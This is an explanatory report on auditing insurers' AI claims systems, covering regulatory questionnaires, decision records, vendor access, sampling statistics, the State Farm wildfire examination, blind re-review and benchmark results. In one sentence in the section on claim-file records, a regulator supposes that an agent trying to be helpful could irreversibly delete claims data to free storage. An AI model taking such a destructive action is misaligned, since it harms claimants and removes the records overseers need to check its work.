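Twelve states tried out the questionnaire from March to September 2026: Connecticut, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and Vermont in the Northeast; Florida, Louisiana, Maryland and Virginia in the South; Iowa and Wisconsin in the Midwest; and California and Colorado in the West. The NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) describes a plan to focus on insurers based in each state and spend the most time on systems that could cause serious harm. Some states used the questions in examinations they had already scheduled, while others sent them as a separate inquiry. Each state could change the questions, which made them easier to fit to a company but makes the answers harder to compare.

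Insurers mainly objected to the questionnaire's scope, its burden and the risk to confidential information. The life insurers' trade group ACLI asked for a "targeted, streamlined, outcome-focused" approach in its comment letter, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025). Regulators kept advisory algorithms in the questionnaire but accepted some narrower wording. The pilot draft limited several questions to "material" systems or effects and dropped "indirectly" from part of Exhibit B. According to March materials from the NAIC (2026), regulators otherwise kept the language broad to collect more information and said they might narrow it after the pilot.

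The burden is a fair concern because an insurer that operates in many states could receive overlapping questions. Version 5.0 lets regulators accept answers the company has already given another state, if they are still current. Insurers also had reason to be wary of requests described as part of a "pilot". Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advised companies to treat a request as "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that might influence what examiners look at later.

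Regulators mostly learned from the pilot how to ask better questions. They found that they needed clearer definitions of materiality, risk assessment and direct consumer impact, and separate counts for older statistical models and generative AI. In version 5.0, they explicitly ask insurers for a model inventory, a request that was only implied in earlier drafts. The published summary of changes doesn't report how many faulty systems the states found, so the pilot is not yet evidence that the questionnaire detects harm.

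Regulators planned to consider a final version of the supplement at the NAIC's fall national meeting, after two more rounds of comment. *2026 Charges* (2026), the working group's web page, listed a session for November 16. Whether the group adopted the supplement there is unconfirmed, so an auditor should check for a later version before using this one. Even without the supplement, states can ask similar questions under their existing examination powers.

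California, one of the pilot states, has also started its own survey. In November, its insurance department asked insurers how they use and govern AI, what role vendors play and how AI has affected their operations. Answers are due on December 30, after a public workshop on December 15, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department will use the answers to decide whether it needs new safeguards or guidance. The survey should give a broader picture than a few examinations can, but it still relies on what insurers report about themselves.

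### What only testing can show

A questionnaire is good for finding out which AI systems an insurer has, who supplies them, which versions are running and when someone last tested them. The answers help an auditor choose where to look, but they can't show that a denial was right. They are also weak evidence that people supervise the software, because an insurer whose doctors sign denials in batches could truthfully answer that a human is in the loop.

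Imsirovic said this was the most consistent answer he got when he asked insurers about governance, though most of what he heard came from conversations and he had seen little documentation. He suggested asking for an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. He also considered a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to any change. Asking for examples is better than asking a yes-or-no question, but an insurer can pick its best one, so the auditor has to test a sample of files to find out how often reviewers change a wrong result.

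### Records for reconstructing one decision

To test a claim file, the auditor needs enough information to reconstruct what the software received, what it produced, and what people did with the result. Many systems built on language models search a library of policy documents and give the model the passages they find, along with written instructions called a prompt, so the auditor needs a record of both the passages and the prompt.

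| Record | Example from the pipe claim | What the auditor can't test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Photographs, both invoice pages, and the text the software extracted | Whether the software missed evidence |
| Retrieved policy text | The exclusion and any added coverage it found | Whether it used the right wording |
| Model and prompt version | Recommender version 3, prompt of March 1 | Which other claims may share a fault |
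| Settings | Fraud threshold, automatic payment limit | Whether a manager's choice caused the result |
| Raw output | "Deny: slow leak", with any score | Whether the adjuster changed the advice |
| Person's action | Documents opened, approval or change | Whether anyone reviewed the claim |
| Timestamps | Times of upload, output, sign-off and mailing | Whether the insurer met its deadlines |
| Letter sent | The letter as the homeowner received it | Whether it gave the real reason |

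Rerunning the claim through the software is a poor substitute for these records. A language model can give different answers to the same input, and the vendor may have withdrawn the version that handled the claim. Different settings can also change how a system behaves, even with the same model. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models did 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when testers raised their computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that such models process. Claims handling is a very different task, but an agent could likewise do better with more time to search a long medical record.

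Existing rules on claim files already cover some of these records. California requires files detailed enough for examiners to reconstruct events and their dates, and insurers must keep them for the current year and the previous four. Regulators wrote those rules for letters and notes, and an insurer may delete software logs much sooner. In the first notice of the examination, the auditor should therefore ask the insurer to preserve its logs. The insurer should also store them where an agent can't delete them. At the August meeting, Nevada's Gennady Stolyarov raised the possibility that an agent trying to be helpful could irreversibly delete claims data to free up storage.

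### A file with one record missing

Suppose the homeowner's supply line really had dripped for months. Her standard policy excludes slow leaks, but she had bought an endorsement (an addition to the policy) that covers hidden leaks up to $10,000. The recommender proposed a denial, the adjuster approved it, and the letter cited the exclusion. The insurer kept everything except the policy text that the software had retrieved.

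The auditor can still show that the denial was wrong, because the policy and the endorsement are on file and reviewers who read both would pay her $8,000. The auditor can also test whether the insurer met its deadline and whether the adjuster opened the endorsement.

The auditor can no longer establish whether the software missed the endorsement or found it and applied the exclusion anyway. The two faults would affect different people. Suppose the insurer denied 1,200 water claims while this version was running, 300 of them from homeowners with the same endorsement. The insurer would need to re-decide those 300 claims if the search missed that one document, but review all 1,200 if the model ignores added coverage generally.

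The insurer could repeat the search today, but someone may have updated the library since the denial. A dated backup of the library would make the repeated search more convincing. Without one, the insurer should review all 1,200 denials, because it lost the record that could have narrowed the review. The auditor should report the missing record as a separate failure and not pass the software on any test that depended on that record.

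### Getting records from vendors

Much of the evidence may be on a vendor's computers. State examination powers apply most clearly to the insurer, so examiners usually have to get a vendor's records through the insurer. The insurer's contract with the vendor may not give it a right to those records. Imsirovic said that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than other controls. In its Model Bulletin, the NAIC expects insurers to seek audit rights and vendor cooperation with regulators in these contracts, where appropriate. Rodriguez reported that Connecticut had proposed ongoing testing, which would give insurers there another reason to insist on these terms.

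The NAIC is also drafting a framework for outside vendors of data and models. Its main goal is to give regulators access to the data and models, according to NOLHGA (2025), the national organization of life and health insurance guaranty associations. Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the drafters expected to keep a requirement that vendors register, but agreed to discuss narrowing it. Direct access would be particularly useful when many insurers rely on one vendor, because regulators could investigate a shared fault once instead of separately at each insurer.

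Vendors often object that their code, data or thresholds are trade secrets. The auditor doesn't need the code for most tests. An insurer can save the inputs and outputs of a vendor's model, and the auditor can submit test claims to the same version. It is harder to do without the thresholds, because they can determine who gets paid, as the Colossus case showed. If the vendor won't provide them, examiners could inspect them on the vendor's premises. An insurer that can't get even that much access has no good way to check the decisions it is responsible for, and the auditor should report this as a finding.

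Regulators can answer many of these objections by citing confidentiality law. State examination laws generally keep examiners' working papers confidential, and many provide that sharing a document with the regulator doesn't waive its legal protection. Under the supplement, regulators should cite the relevant statutes when they request information. The final report usually isn't confidential, and many states publish it, but it can disclose that a program ignored the second page of invoices without revealing any code. These statutes may not cover an outside auditor hired by the insurer, so the auditor and the insurer need to agree on confidentiality before sharing any records.

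The disadvantage is that claimants generally can't see the working papers either. If the software wrongly denied a homeowner's claim, she may learn from the published report that the fault existed, but not that it affected her, unless the regulator orders the insurer to tell her.

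## Sampling claim files and judging the error rate

Once the auditor has a checked list of claims and the records behind them, they must decide how many files to read. Reading all of them is rarely practical, since one disputed denial can take a qualified reviewer an hour, so market conduct examiners read a random sample. The method also works for auditing AI, but a single sample from all of an insurer's claims can easily miss a bad system that handles only a few of them.

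### The first sample

The method comes from the sampling chapter of the NAIC's *Market Regulation Handbook* (2017 edition). The contents list of a later edition, the NAIC's *Overview of Market Regulation Oversight*, moves sampling from Chapter 14 to Chapter 17 but keeps the same section headings. The method has probably changed little, but an examiner should confirm the figures below in the current edition.

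Examiners first define the population by stating the process, period and location they are examining. They also need to state whether they are counting patients, claims or decisions, because one patient can have several denials.

Examiners draw files at random, so that every item on the list has the same chance of selection. The insurer should neither pick the files nor shorten the list beforehand. The NAIC gives the example of a company programmer who cuts 500,000 policies to 500 before examiners choose 50. The shorter list might contain no claims that closed without payment, and examiners could not tell this from the 50 files.

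Each file passes or fails each test, and the examiners count the failures. For a population of 10,000 claims, the Handbook's table calls for a sample of 109 files.

| Errors in 109 files | Error rate in the sample | Chance of so few errors if the true rate were 7% | Draw a second sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | Under 0.1% | No |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.3% | No |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.5% | No |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.8% | No |
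| 4 | 3.7% | 11.3% | Yes |
| 7 | 6.4% | 50.2% | Yes |

The chances in the third column come from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing files from a fixed pile without putting any back. If *N* claims contain *K* errors and the examiner draws *n* files, the chance of finding exactly *x* errors is:

P(*x*) = C(*K*, *x*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *x*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* files from *a*. With 10,000 claims and a true error rate of 7%, *K* is 700. The chances of zero, one, two and three errors in 109 files add up to 4.8%. Because this is below 5%, an examiner who finds three errors can rule out an error rate of 7% or more with 95% confidence and stop. An examiner who finds four errors can't rule out a 7% rate, because four or fewer errors would turn up 11.3% of the time at that rate.

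The printed table appears to contain a mistake. For populations of 3,500 and 5,000 claims, it calls for a second sample after three errors, although the chances are 4.8% and 4.9%, low enough for the examiner to stop under the Handbook's 5% rule.

The required sample grows much more slowly than the population. The table specifies 76 files for 200 claims, 105 for 1,000 and 109 for 50,000. The percentage of claims that examiners read is therefore a poor measure of how reliable the result is, even if an insurer objects that they read only 1%.

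Examiners can make two kinds of mistake at this stage. In a false alarm, they draw a second sample from an insurer that complies with the law. This happens often, since an insurer with a true error rate of 3% has about a 41% chance of showing four or more errors in 109 files. In a failed alarm, an insurer with too many errors passes without further review. Under the table, the chance of this is below 5% when the true error rate is 7% or higher. It is sensible to accept many false alarms to avoid a few failed ones, because a false alarm wastes some staff time, while a failed alarm leaves claimants to bear the insurer's errors.

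Some auditors use smaller samples and accept only a perfect result. With 200 claims, a sample of 38 files with no errors is enough to rule out a 7% error rate. But an insurer with a 3% error rate would fail this test more than 71% of the time, and the examiner would then need the larger sample. The NAIC recommends this method only where examiners already have reason to expect a low error rate.

### Two different uses of 7%

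In the first sample, 7% is the tolerance level, the error rate that examiners must confidently rule out to stop. It is also the benchmark error rate for claims, above which the Handbook presumes a general business practice. The NAIC strongly cautions readers not to confuse the tolerance level with the benchmark.

An examiner who finds four errors in 109 files doesn't yet know the true error rate well enough to compare it with the 7% benchmark. It's therefore too early to say that the insurer passed because its sample rate of 3.7% is below the benchmark, or that it failed because it needed a second sample.

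The NAIC adds that the first sample cannot establish with confidence that the true error rate is above 7%. That is good advice for most results but too strict for extreme ones. If the true rate were 7%, an examiner would find 13 or more errors in 109 files only about 4% of the time. An examiner who found 30 errors would still want a second sample to estimate the rate precisely, but could already be confident that it was above 7%.

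The second sample has to be large enough to estimate the rate itself. The Handbook gives this approximation for its size:

*n* = *N z*² *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ [(*N* − 1)*e*² + *z*² *p*(1 − *p*)]

The examiner supplies *p*, a best guess at the error rate, and *e*, the margin of error. For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. Suppose the first sample contained six errors, an error rate of 5.5%, and the examiner wants a margin of two percentage points. The formula then gives a sample size of 476 files.

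If 40 of those files fail, the estimated error rate is 8.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6.0% to 10.8%. The estimate is above the 7% benchmark, but part of the interval is below it. The sampling chapter doesn't specify whether only the estimate or the whole interval must exceed 7%, and an insurer facing a penalty will argue for the whole interval. With 46 errors, the whole interval would be above 7%. An examiner who expects a dispute should report the interval and consider a larger sample.

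The NAIC describes the 7% benchmark as historical and gives no calculation to support it. In states where a single act can break the law, the benchmark doesn't determine whether there was a violation, and examiners use the sample to estimate how many there were.

### State Farm General and the Los Angeles fires

A recent California examination shows how easily people can misread a sample. After wildfires destroyed much of Pacific Palisades and Altadena in January 2025, the state examined how State Farm General, a large homeowners insurer, had handled the resulting claims. The examiners did not attribute any violation to AI, and the company mostly blamed oversights by its claim handlers, so the case is useful here only for its method.

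The California Department of Insurance's *Website Published Report of the Targeted Market Conduct Examination* (2026) lists 398 alleged violations from 220 files, which the examiners drew at random within four groups. Two of the alleged violations were general findings that belong to no group.

| Group | Claims listed | Files read | Claims each file represents | Alleged violations | Violations per file |
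|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke and ash | 2,900 | 70 | 41 | 134 | 1.9 |
| Closed claims | 5,336 | 70 | 76 | 71 | 1.0 |
| Open claims | 3,978 | 70 | 57 | 181 | 2.6 |
| Complaints to the company | 87 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1.0 |

The NAIC defines the error ratio as the percentage of files in error, so a file with six violations counts once. Dividing 398 violations by 220 files gives an average of 1.8 violations per file, not an error rate, which can't exceed 100%. The California Department of Insurance's *Accusation, Order to Show Cause, Notice of Penalties, Notice of Hearing* (2026) describes a file with six alleged violations. State Farm allegedly took 88 days to investigate, sent no updates, refused parts of the claim without written reasons, made an unreasonably low offer, failed to name a main contact after repeatedly changing adjusters, and gave the policyholder the wrong deadline for suing.

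The department found violations in 114 of the 220 files, or 52%. This error rate applies only to the sample, not to all of the fire claims, because the examiners sampled the groups at different rates. Complaints made up less than 1% of the listed claims but nearly 5% of the sampled files. To estimate the overall rate, an examiner multiplies each group's error rate by its share of all claims and adds the results.

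For each group, the published documents give the number of violations but not the number of affected files, so nobody outside the department can calculate the weighted rate exactly. The possible splits of the 114 affected files among the groups give a range from about 40% to 63%, before allowing for sampling error. The rate would be lowest if the affected files were mostly smoke claims and complaints, and highest if they were mostly closed claims.

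Those limits assume that no claim is on two lists, but some may be. The lists add up to 12,301 claims, while *California takes legal action against State Farm* (California Department of Insurance, 2026) puts the company's residential fire claims at about 11,300. In addition, the smoke group includes both open and closed claims. A claim on two lists would have had two chances of being selected, and a careful estimate would correct for that.

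The 52% also combines serious and minor faults, from low offers to missing fraud warnings on forms. California doesn't need a rate above 7% to impose a penalty, but separate rates for each test would better show what the company should fix first. The examiners cited 18 failures to accept or deny a claim within 40 days, which affected at most 8% of the sampled files, only slightly above the benchmark. The 79 late or missing status letters could have affected as many as 36%.

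#### The company's reply

Wolffe (2026) reports in *California moves to penalize State Farm for delaying, underpaying wildfire claims* that State Farm called most of the problems "administrative or process-related". The company also stressed that the department had relied on a sample of 220 files, according to California Insider's *California Insurance Regulators Say State Farm Mishandled Wildfire Claims*. The sample size is a weak objection, because a 52% error rate in a simple random sample of 220 files would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Weighting complicates the calculation, but it wouldn't bring the error rate anywhere near 7%.

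In its replies to the examiners, State Farm accepted many of the facts but repeatedly described the errors as "file-specific" and not a general practice. A particular late letter may have had a cause specific to its file, but the sample measures how often errors occur, and separate oversights by many employees can still add up to a high rate.

Some of the findings reflected company rules rather than oversights. In 21 instances, State Farm had taken depreciation on parts of a building that the examiners said don't normally need replacing, such as foundations and framing. The company defended those deductions as correct under its policy. It also defended charging the cost of environmental tests against the policyholder's coverage limit, which the examiners saw in six cases. Staff meetings, State Farm's usual remedy, might reduce the number of forgotten letters, but they wouldn't change a method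 that the company defends in every file.

The examination recovered $41,914.90 for policyholders, almost a third of it from a single debris-removal payment of $12,923.98. The total excludes $96,039.53 in lost rent that State Farm paid on one claim before the department asked about it. When a few files account for most of the money, a sample large enough to estimate an error rate may be far too small to estimate the total underpayment.

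#### From the sample to a penalty

In May 2026 the department began a case that could lead to a fine and a license suspension of up to a year for State Farm General. Cueto (2026) reports in *State Farm faces new pressure from fire survivors* that the fine could reach roughly $4 million for the violations found so far. That figure covers violations in the sampled files and 34 more that came from complaints, but not any in the thousands of claims that nobody read.

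Every Fire Survivor's Network petitioned in June to join the case. Its lawyer said the network would offer statistical evidence that the sample understated the total number of violations by an order of magnitude (Rivera, 2026, *Wildfire survivors seek legal standing in State Farm Enforcement proceedings*). Weighting the violations per file by group gives a rough projection of 21,000 violations, more than 50 times the number cited. At $5,000 each, the penalty would exceed $100 million. The arithmetic is sound if the lists don't overlap much, but a judge might well refuse to penalize violations in files that no one has examined. The projection better supports reopening the other claims, which the network has also requested.

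The violations remain allegations. Jacobs (2026) reported that State Farm had asked for until June 14 to respond, and the case still had no judge a few days after that date. Los Angeles County filed its own suit over the company's fire claims on August 31, according to Insurance Business' *Los Angeles County hits State Farm with lawsuit over wildfire claims handling* (2026). Law360's *LA County Says State Farm Botched Fires Claims Handling* reports that the county alleges systemic violations of consumer protection law. Ricardo Lara, the commissioner who brought the state's case, is leaving office because of term limits. Jane Kim, a consumer advocate, will succeed him (Jergler, 2026, *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*), so she may decide any penalty.

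### A bad system inside a good average

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims and AI handles 5% of them. The AI gets 40% of its claims wrong, and the staff get 2% of theirs wrong.

| Handled by | Claims | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| Staff | 9,500 | 2% | 190 |
| All | 10,000 | 3.9% | 390 |

The overall rate of 3.9% is well below the benchmark. In about 38% of first samples, the examiner would find three errors or fewer and stop. Otherwise, the examiner would draw a second sample, which would probably produce an estimate near 3.9%, and the insurer would pass. The average first sample would include only five or six claims handled by AI, too few to judge the system.

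The remedy is to sample the claims the AI handled as a separate subgroup, or stratum. For 500 claims, the Handbook's table calls for 83 files and allows two errors. At a 40% error rate, the auditor should find about 33 errors, so the system has almost no chance of passing. The auditor would sample another 109 files from the claims that staff handled, for a total of 192.

The auditor then has to weight the results, as in the State Farm case. Suppose 33 of the 83 AI files and two of the 109 staff files fail. Adding them gives 35 errors in 192 files, or 18%, which greatly overstates the insurer's overall error rate. Weighting the AI files at 5% and the staff files at 95% gives 3.7%. The report should give both the overall rate, which the insurer will want to quote, and the AI's 40% error rate, which the affected claimants need.

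Model version is usually the most important way to divide AI claims, since a new version or a changed prompt can introduce new errors. The NAIC warns examiners not to apply findings from a Chicago office to one in Philadelphia. For the same reason, a clean sample from version 3 is not evidence about version 4. Denials also need their own stratum, because approvals would otherwise far outnumber them in the sample.

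Each stratum adds files to review. Four versions, each divided into approvals and denials, make eight strata and require roughly 800 files. An auditor who can't review that many should start with denials of urgent care and large losses. If a version ran for only two days and denied 40 claims, the auditor can read all 40.

More strata also produce more false alarms. A system with a true error rate of 2% has about a 17% chance of showing four or more errors in 109 files. Across 20 such systems, the auditor should expect three or four to need a second sample even though little is wrong with them. It would be unfair to call a system faulty on the first sample unless the result was extreme. The auditor should also choose the strata before reading any files, because anyone who keeps dividing the results afterward will eventually find a group that looks bad by chance.

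### Errors that repeat across similar claims

A program that misreads one plumber's invoice will probably misread others in the same format. The sampling formulas remain valid when errors repeat this way, as long as the auditor draws each file at random, because the hypergeometric formula applies regardless of why errors occur or whether they resemble one another.

Shortcuts in drawing the files cause problems. If an auditor reads ten claims from each of ten repair companies, and each company uses a single invoice format, the 100 files may contain little more information than ten. Taking every hundredth file from a random starting point, which the Handbook allows, is normally fine. But if the software processes claims in batches of 100, the auditor could read the claim in the same position in every batch. Choosing files with a random number generator avoids both problems.

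The larger risk is that the examiner stops too soon. In the earlier example, a document reader caused an insurer to wrongly deny 2,000 of its 100,000 homeowners claims. A sample of 109 files would contain about two of those denials on average. About 82% of the time it would contain three or fewer, and an examiner following the table would stop.

An examiner who studied the two failures instead of only counting them might notice that both involved the same invoice format. The examiner would then list every claim with that format and draw a new random sample from them. If there were 2,100 such claims, nearly every file in the new sample would fail, and the insurer would have trouble calling the error isolated.

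Examiners may also follow a lead instead of sampling at random. If they pick out 20 suspicious files and find ten violations, the NAIC allows them to cite the ten violations but not a 50% error rate. If software handled the claims, those ten files may still be enough to find the faulty instruction, and examiners can then use the insurer's logs to identify every claim it affected.

### Checking every claim by computer

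Sampling is unnecessary when a computer can check a rule on every claim, for example by counting the days between proof of claim and decision, recalculating a payment from its recorded inputs, or searching every valuation report for a particular deduction. The later edition of the Handbook has a chapter on automated examination tools, with a section on claims.

Checking every claim by computer removes sampling error but not mistakes in the data. If the insurer recorded the date of a resent invoice instead of the first upload, the computer will pass a claim that was handled late. The auditor therefore needs to read some files the computer passed as well as some it flagged.

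Suppose the computer flags 3,000 of 100,000 claims as late. The auditor reads a random 300 of those and finds that 270 were late, which suggests about 2,700 late decisions among the flagged claims. The auditor also reads a random 299 of the 97,000 unflagged claims and finds none late. This rules out a late rate of 1% or more among the unflagged claims with 95% confidence, so the computer probably missed fewer than 970. The insurer's total is then between about 2,700 and 3,700. This is a far better estimate than the computer or a sample of 599 files would give alone.

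The auditor can use the same design when a second AI model screens denials for likely mistakes. The share of denials that the second model flags is not an error rate, because it will flag some correct decisions and miss some wrong ones. It may also miss the same kinds of errors that the model under examination makes. The auditor can estimate how many wrong denials it missed only by reviewing a random sample of those it didn't flag.

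### Ruling out rare failures

A 7% threshold is much too lenient for wrongful denials of urgent care, and the standard sample of 109 files is too small to support a stricter one. Even if every file passes, the auditor can rule out only error rates above about 2.7%. At that rate, 10,000 urgent requests would include 270 wrong decisions.

The number of clean files needed for a stricter limit is easy to calculate. If a fraction *p* of decisions are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen files all pass is about (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, so:

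*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

| Error rate to rule out | Files needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 7% | 42 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the auditor finds the number of files to review by dividing three by the error rate to be ruled out. The formula assumes a very large population, and a smaller one needs somewhat fewer files. For 10,000 claims, ruling out a 0.1% error rate takes about 2,590 files. At an hour per file, that is more than a year's work for one reviewer.

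These numbers hold only if every file passes. If one of the 299 fails, the auditor can no longer rule out a 1% error rate, and can't fix that by reading a few more files until the result looks better. A plan that allows for one failure needs 473 files from the start.

Auditors can often read fewer files by sampling where failures are likely. Suppose an insurer makes 100,000 decisions, and 50 of them are wrongful denials of urgent care. An auditor sampling from all the decisions would have to read about 5,800 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the insurer's records identify 2,000 urgent denials that include all 50, about 115 files are enough. This reduction depends on the insurer having labeled the urgent requests correctly, so the auditor should also read some of the denials labeled routine.

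## Testing whether decisions and payments are right

Before an auditor can calculate an error rate from a sample, someone must work out the right outcome for each file. The auditor needs only the dates to test a deadline, but for a coverage decision or a payment, qualified reviewers have to decide the closed claim again without knowing what the software concluded. The auditor then scores the AI's outcome against the reviewers' outcome, called the reference decision.

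### Deciding closed claims again

For each sampled claim, the auditor prepares a packet for a reviewer with the policy in force at the time of the loss, the original evidence, and any clinical criteria or other rules that applied. The packet leaves out the AI's output, the adjuster's comments on it, the decision letter, the payment and the result of any appeal, because a reviewer who knows that the insurer denied a claim may look harder for reasons to deny it. A batch of only denials would also reveal the insurer's decisions, so the auditor should mix in approved claims.

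Reviewers need the original documents, because the software's extracted text might omit the second page of an invoice. The packet should also exclude evidence that arrived after the decision. If the homeowner's plumber wrote a clearer report a month after the denial, a reviewer who read it would be judging the claim on evidence the insurer didn't have. The auditor can show reviewers the later evidence in a second round, since the insurer may owe the homeowner money even if its first decision was reasonable.

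Two reviewers decide each file separately. An experienced property adjuster is a good choice for the burst pipe claim, and a physician in the right specialty for a dispute over medical necessity. Neither reviewer should work for the insurer's claims department or the software vendor. They need three options: pay, deny, or answer that the file doesn't contain enough evidence to decide. Without the third they would have to guess, and when two experts can't decide a file, the insurer often didn't investigate it properly.

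*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a system that can also classify a medical bill as supported, unsupported or insufficiently documented. The system stores the language model's original verdict beside the final result, so an auditor can tell whether the model or a later check caused an error.

### When the reviewers disagree

The auditor should write the rule for settling disagreements before anyone opens a file. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, two reviewers judged whether patients qualified for trials, and a third settled the seven cases on which they differed. Audit reviewers could instead discuss a file until they agree, which costs less, but the more senior or more stubborn reviewer's view may prevail. A third reviewer is therefore safer when the result could lead to a penalty.

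Two adjusters will seldom arrive at the same repair estimate, so the auditor might treat estimates within 5% of each other as agreement and use the midpoint. If the third reviewer considers both answers reasonable, the auditor should list the file as disputed and count neither answer as an error.

The auditor should also report how often the first two reviewers agreed before anyone settled their differences. The plain percentage can mislead, because two people who uphold nearly every denial will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

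κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of files on which the reviewers agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer chose each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers read 100 denials and agree on 90. If each upheld 50, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5, and kappa is 0.8. If each upheld 90, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa is only 0.44. In the second case, the reviewers called 15 denials wrong between them but agreed on only five. That is poor agreement for an audit mainly about wrong denials, so the auditor should clarify the instructions and start again before scoring any AI.

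A high kappa doesn't show that the reviewers are right, because two people who learned the same mistake will agree with each other. Adding a third reviewer and using the majority decision reduces the effect of independent mistakes. If each reviewer errs on 3% of files, a perfect AI scored against one of them would appear to be wrong on 3% of files. If their errors are independent, the majority of three would be wrong on only about 0.3%. The real improvement is smaller because an ambiguous clause can mislead all three.

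### Scoring facts, coverage, amount and reasons separately

An overall score doesn't show where an error came from. Suppose the homeowner's supply line broke suddenly, she also has the endorsement that covers hidden leaks, and the reviewers would pay her $8,000. The AI could make several different errors on this claim.

| AI's answer | Facts | Coverage | Amount | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow leak, excluded, $0 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
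| Sudden break, covered, $6,500 | Cause right, repair cost wrong | Right | Wrong | Right on coverage, wrong on cost |
| Slow leak, covered by the endorsement, $8,000 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |

An auditor who checked only payments would pass the last answer, but the same misreading would cost a homeowner without an endorsement $8,000.

It also helps to score coverage a second time, by asking whether the AI applied the policy correctly to the facts it found. If the AI misread the invoice as describing a slow leak and then correctly applied the exclusion, it needs a better document reader. If it also overlooked the endorsement, as in the first row, the insurer has two faults to fix.

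Reviewers judge whether the AI's stated reasons would justify its decision. They need a different test to find out whether the AI actually based the decision on those reasons.

### Why past decisions and appeals make poor reference decisions

Comparing an AI's decisions with the thousands an insurer already has on file is inexpensive, but it measures how often the AI agrees with the company, even where the company was wrong. Suppose staff denied 1,000 claims, 130 of them wrongly, which is the 13% rate that federal inspectors estimated for Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials. An AI that copied every denial would repeat all 130 errors and agree with the company 100% of the time, so it would score higher than an AI that decided every claim correctly, which would agree only 87% of the time.

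The warranty test by Mo and colleagues had this problem. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites evidence that many health insurance decisions are wrong, whether people or older algorithms made them.

Few claims are appealed, and an insurer that rejects an internal appeal is only repeating its own decision, so appeal results are less independent than they look. External reviewers are a better source, but the cases they see are unusual. ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says* describes a study of 51,394 cases in New York, where a patient normally has to lose twice with the insurer before an outside reviewer hears the case. Reviewers overturned 46.7% of those denials.

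That rate depends heavily on which cases reach review. It rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, according to Healthcare Dive, which lists human error, outdated clinical criteria and insurers' misconduct among the possible reasons for denials. Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* reports a similar rate of 46% across four states, though the rate varies widely between them. For genetic tests in cancer care, UCSF's *Insurance Appeals* reports a rate of nearly one-third. Like the figures for internal appeals, these are not error rates for all denials.

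An external ruling can still be a good reference decision for its own file if the outside reviewer had only evidence that the insurer also had. The auditor could include a few such files in the blind review to check the reviewers.

### InsClaimBench

The most complete public test of AI on claims decisions is *InsClaimBench*, which a team mainly from Fudan University in Shanghai published in October 2026. It contains 3,780 synthetic auto, property and health claims, and its reference answers cover each step from single facts to the final payment.

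Experts and language models broke down policy terms, insurance law and the knowledge of claims experts into small rules that are either true or false for a given claim, such as whether the event fell within the insurance period. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then wrote claim files containing evidence that made each rule true or false. Formulas written by experts combine the rules into three larger judgments: whether the contract and claimant are eligible, what happened and what caused the loss, and whether coverage applies after exclusions. A claim is payable only if it passes all three, and another formula calculates the payment. The claims involve 86,656 rule judgments, or about 23 per claim.

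To check these answers, four claims experts judged roughly 10% of the material without seeing the reference answers. They worked in pairs, much as an auditor's reviewers would. The first pair agreed on 91.54% of judgments, compared with about 52% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.822. The second pair's kappa was 0.805.

The team then tested six models. The bottom row gives the experts' results on their smaller sample, and the last column gives accuracy on the amount alone.

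| | Single rules right | Every rule in the claim right | Payout decision right | Decision and amount right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.48% | 36.90% | 80.05% | 69.72% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 94.58% | 31.96% | 79.29% | 73.15% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.13% | 26.51% | 77.46% | 69.21% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.85% | 26.43% | 76.64% | 64.88% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.31% | 14.68% | 80.19% | 64.26% |
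| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.48% | 15.03% | 74.23% | 47.54% |
| Claims experts | 93.99% | 92.46% | 96.79% | 96.32% |

The drop from 95.48% to 36.90% is mostly due to the number of rules each claim must pass. If a model is right on 95.48% of rules and its errors are unrelated, it would get all 23 right in only about 35% of claims. An insurer that advertises 95% accuracy on individual checks could therefore be making at least one mistake in most of its claims.

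Many of those mistakes don't change the outcome. In 48% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, the payout decision was right even though the model had misjudged at least one rule. Misreading one exclusion may not matter if another rule already bars the claim.

An audit that tested only the decision to pay or deny would have ranked Kimi-K2.6 first, because it made the most correct decisions, but it came fifth when the amount also had to be right. The correct amount for a denial is always zero, so calculation errors occur only on claims that the insurer should pay.

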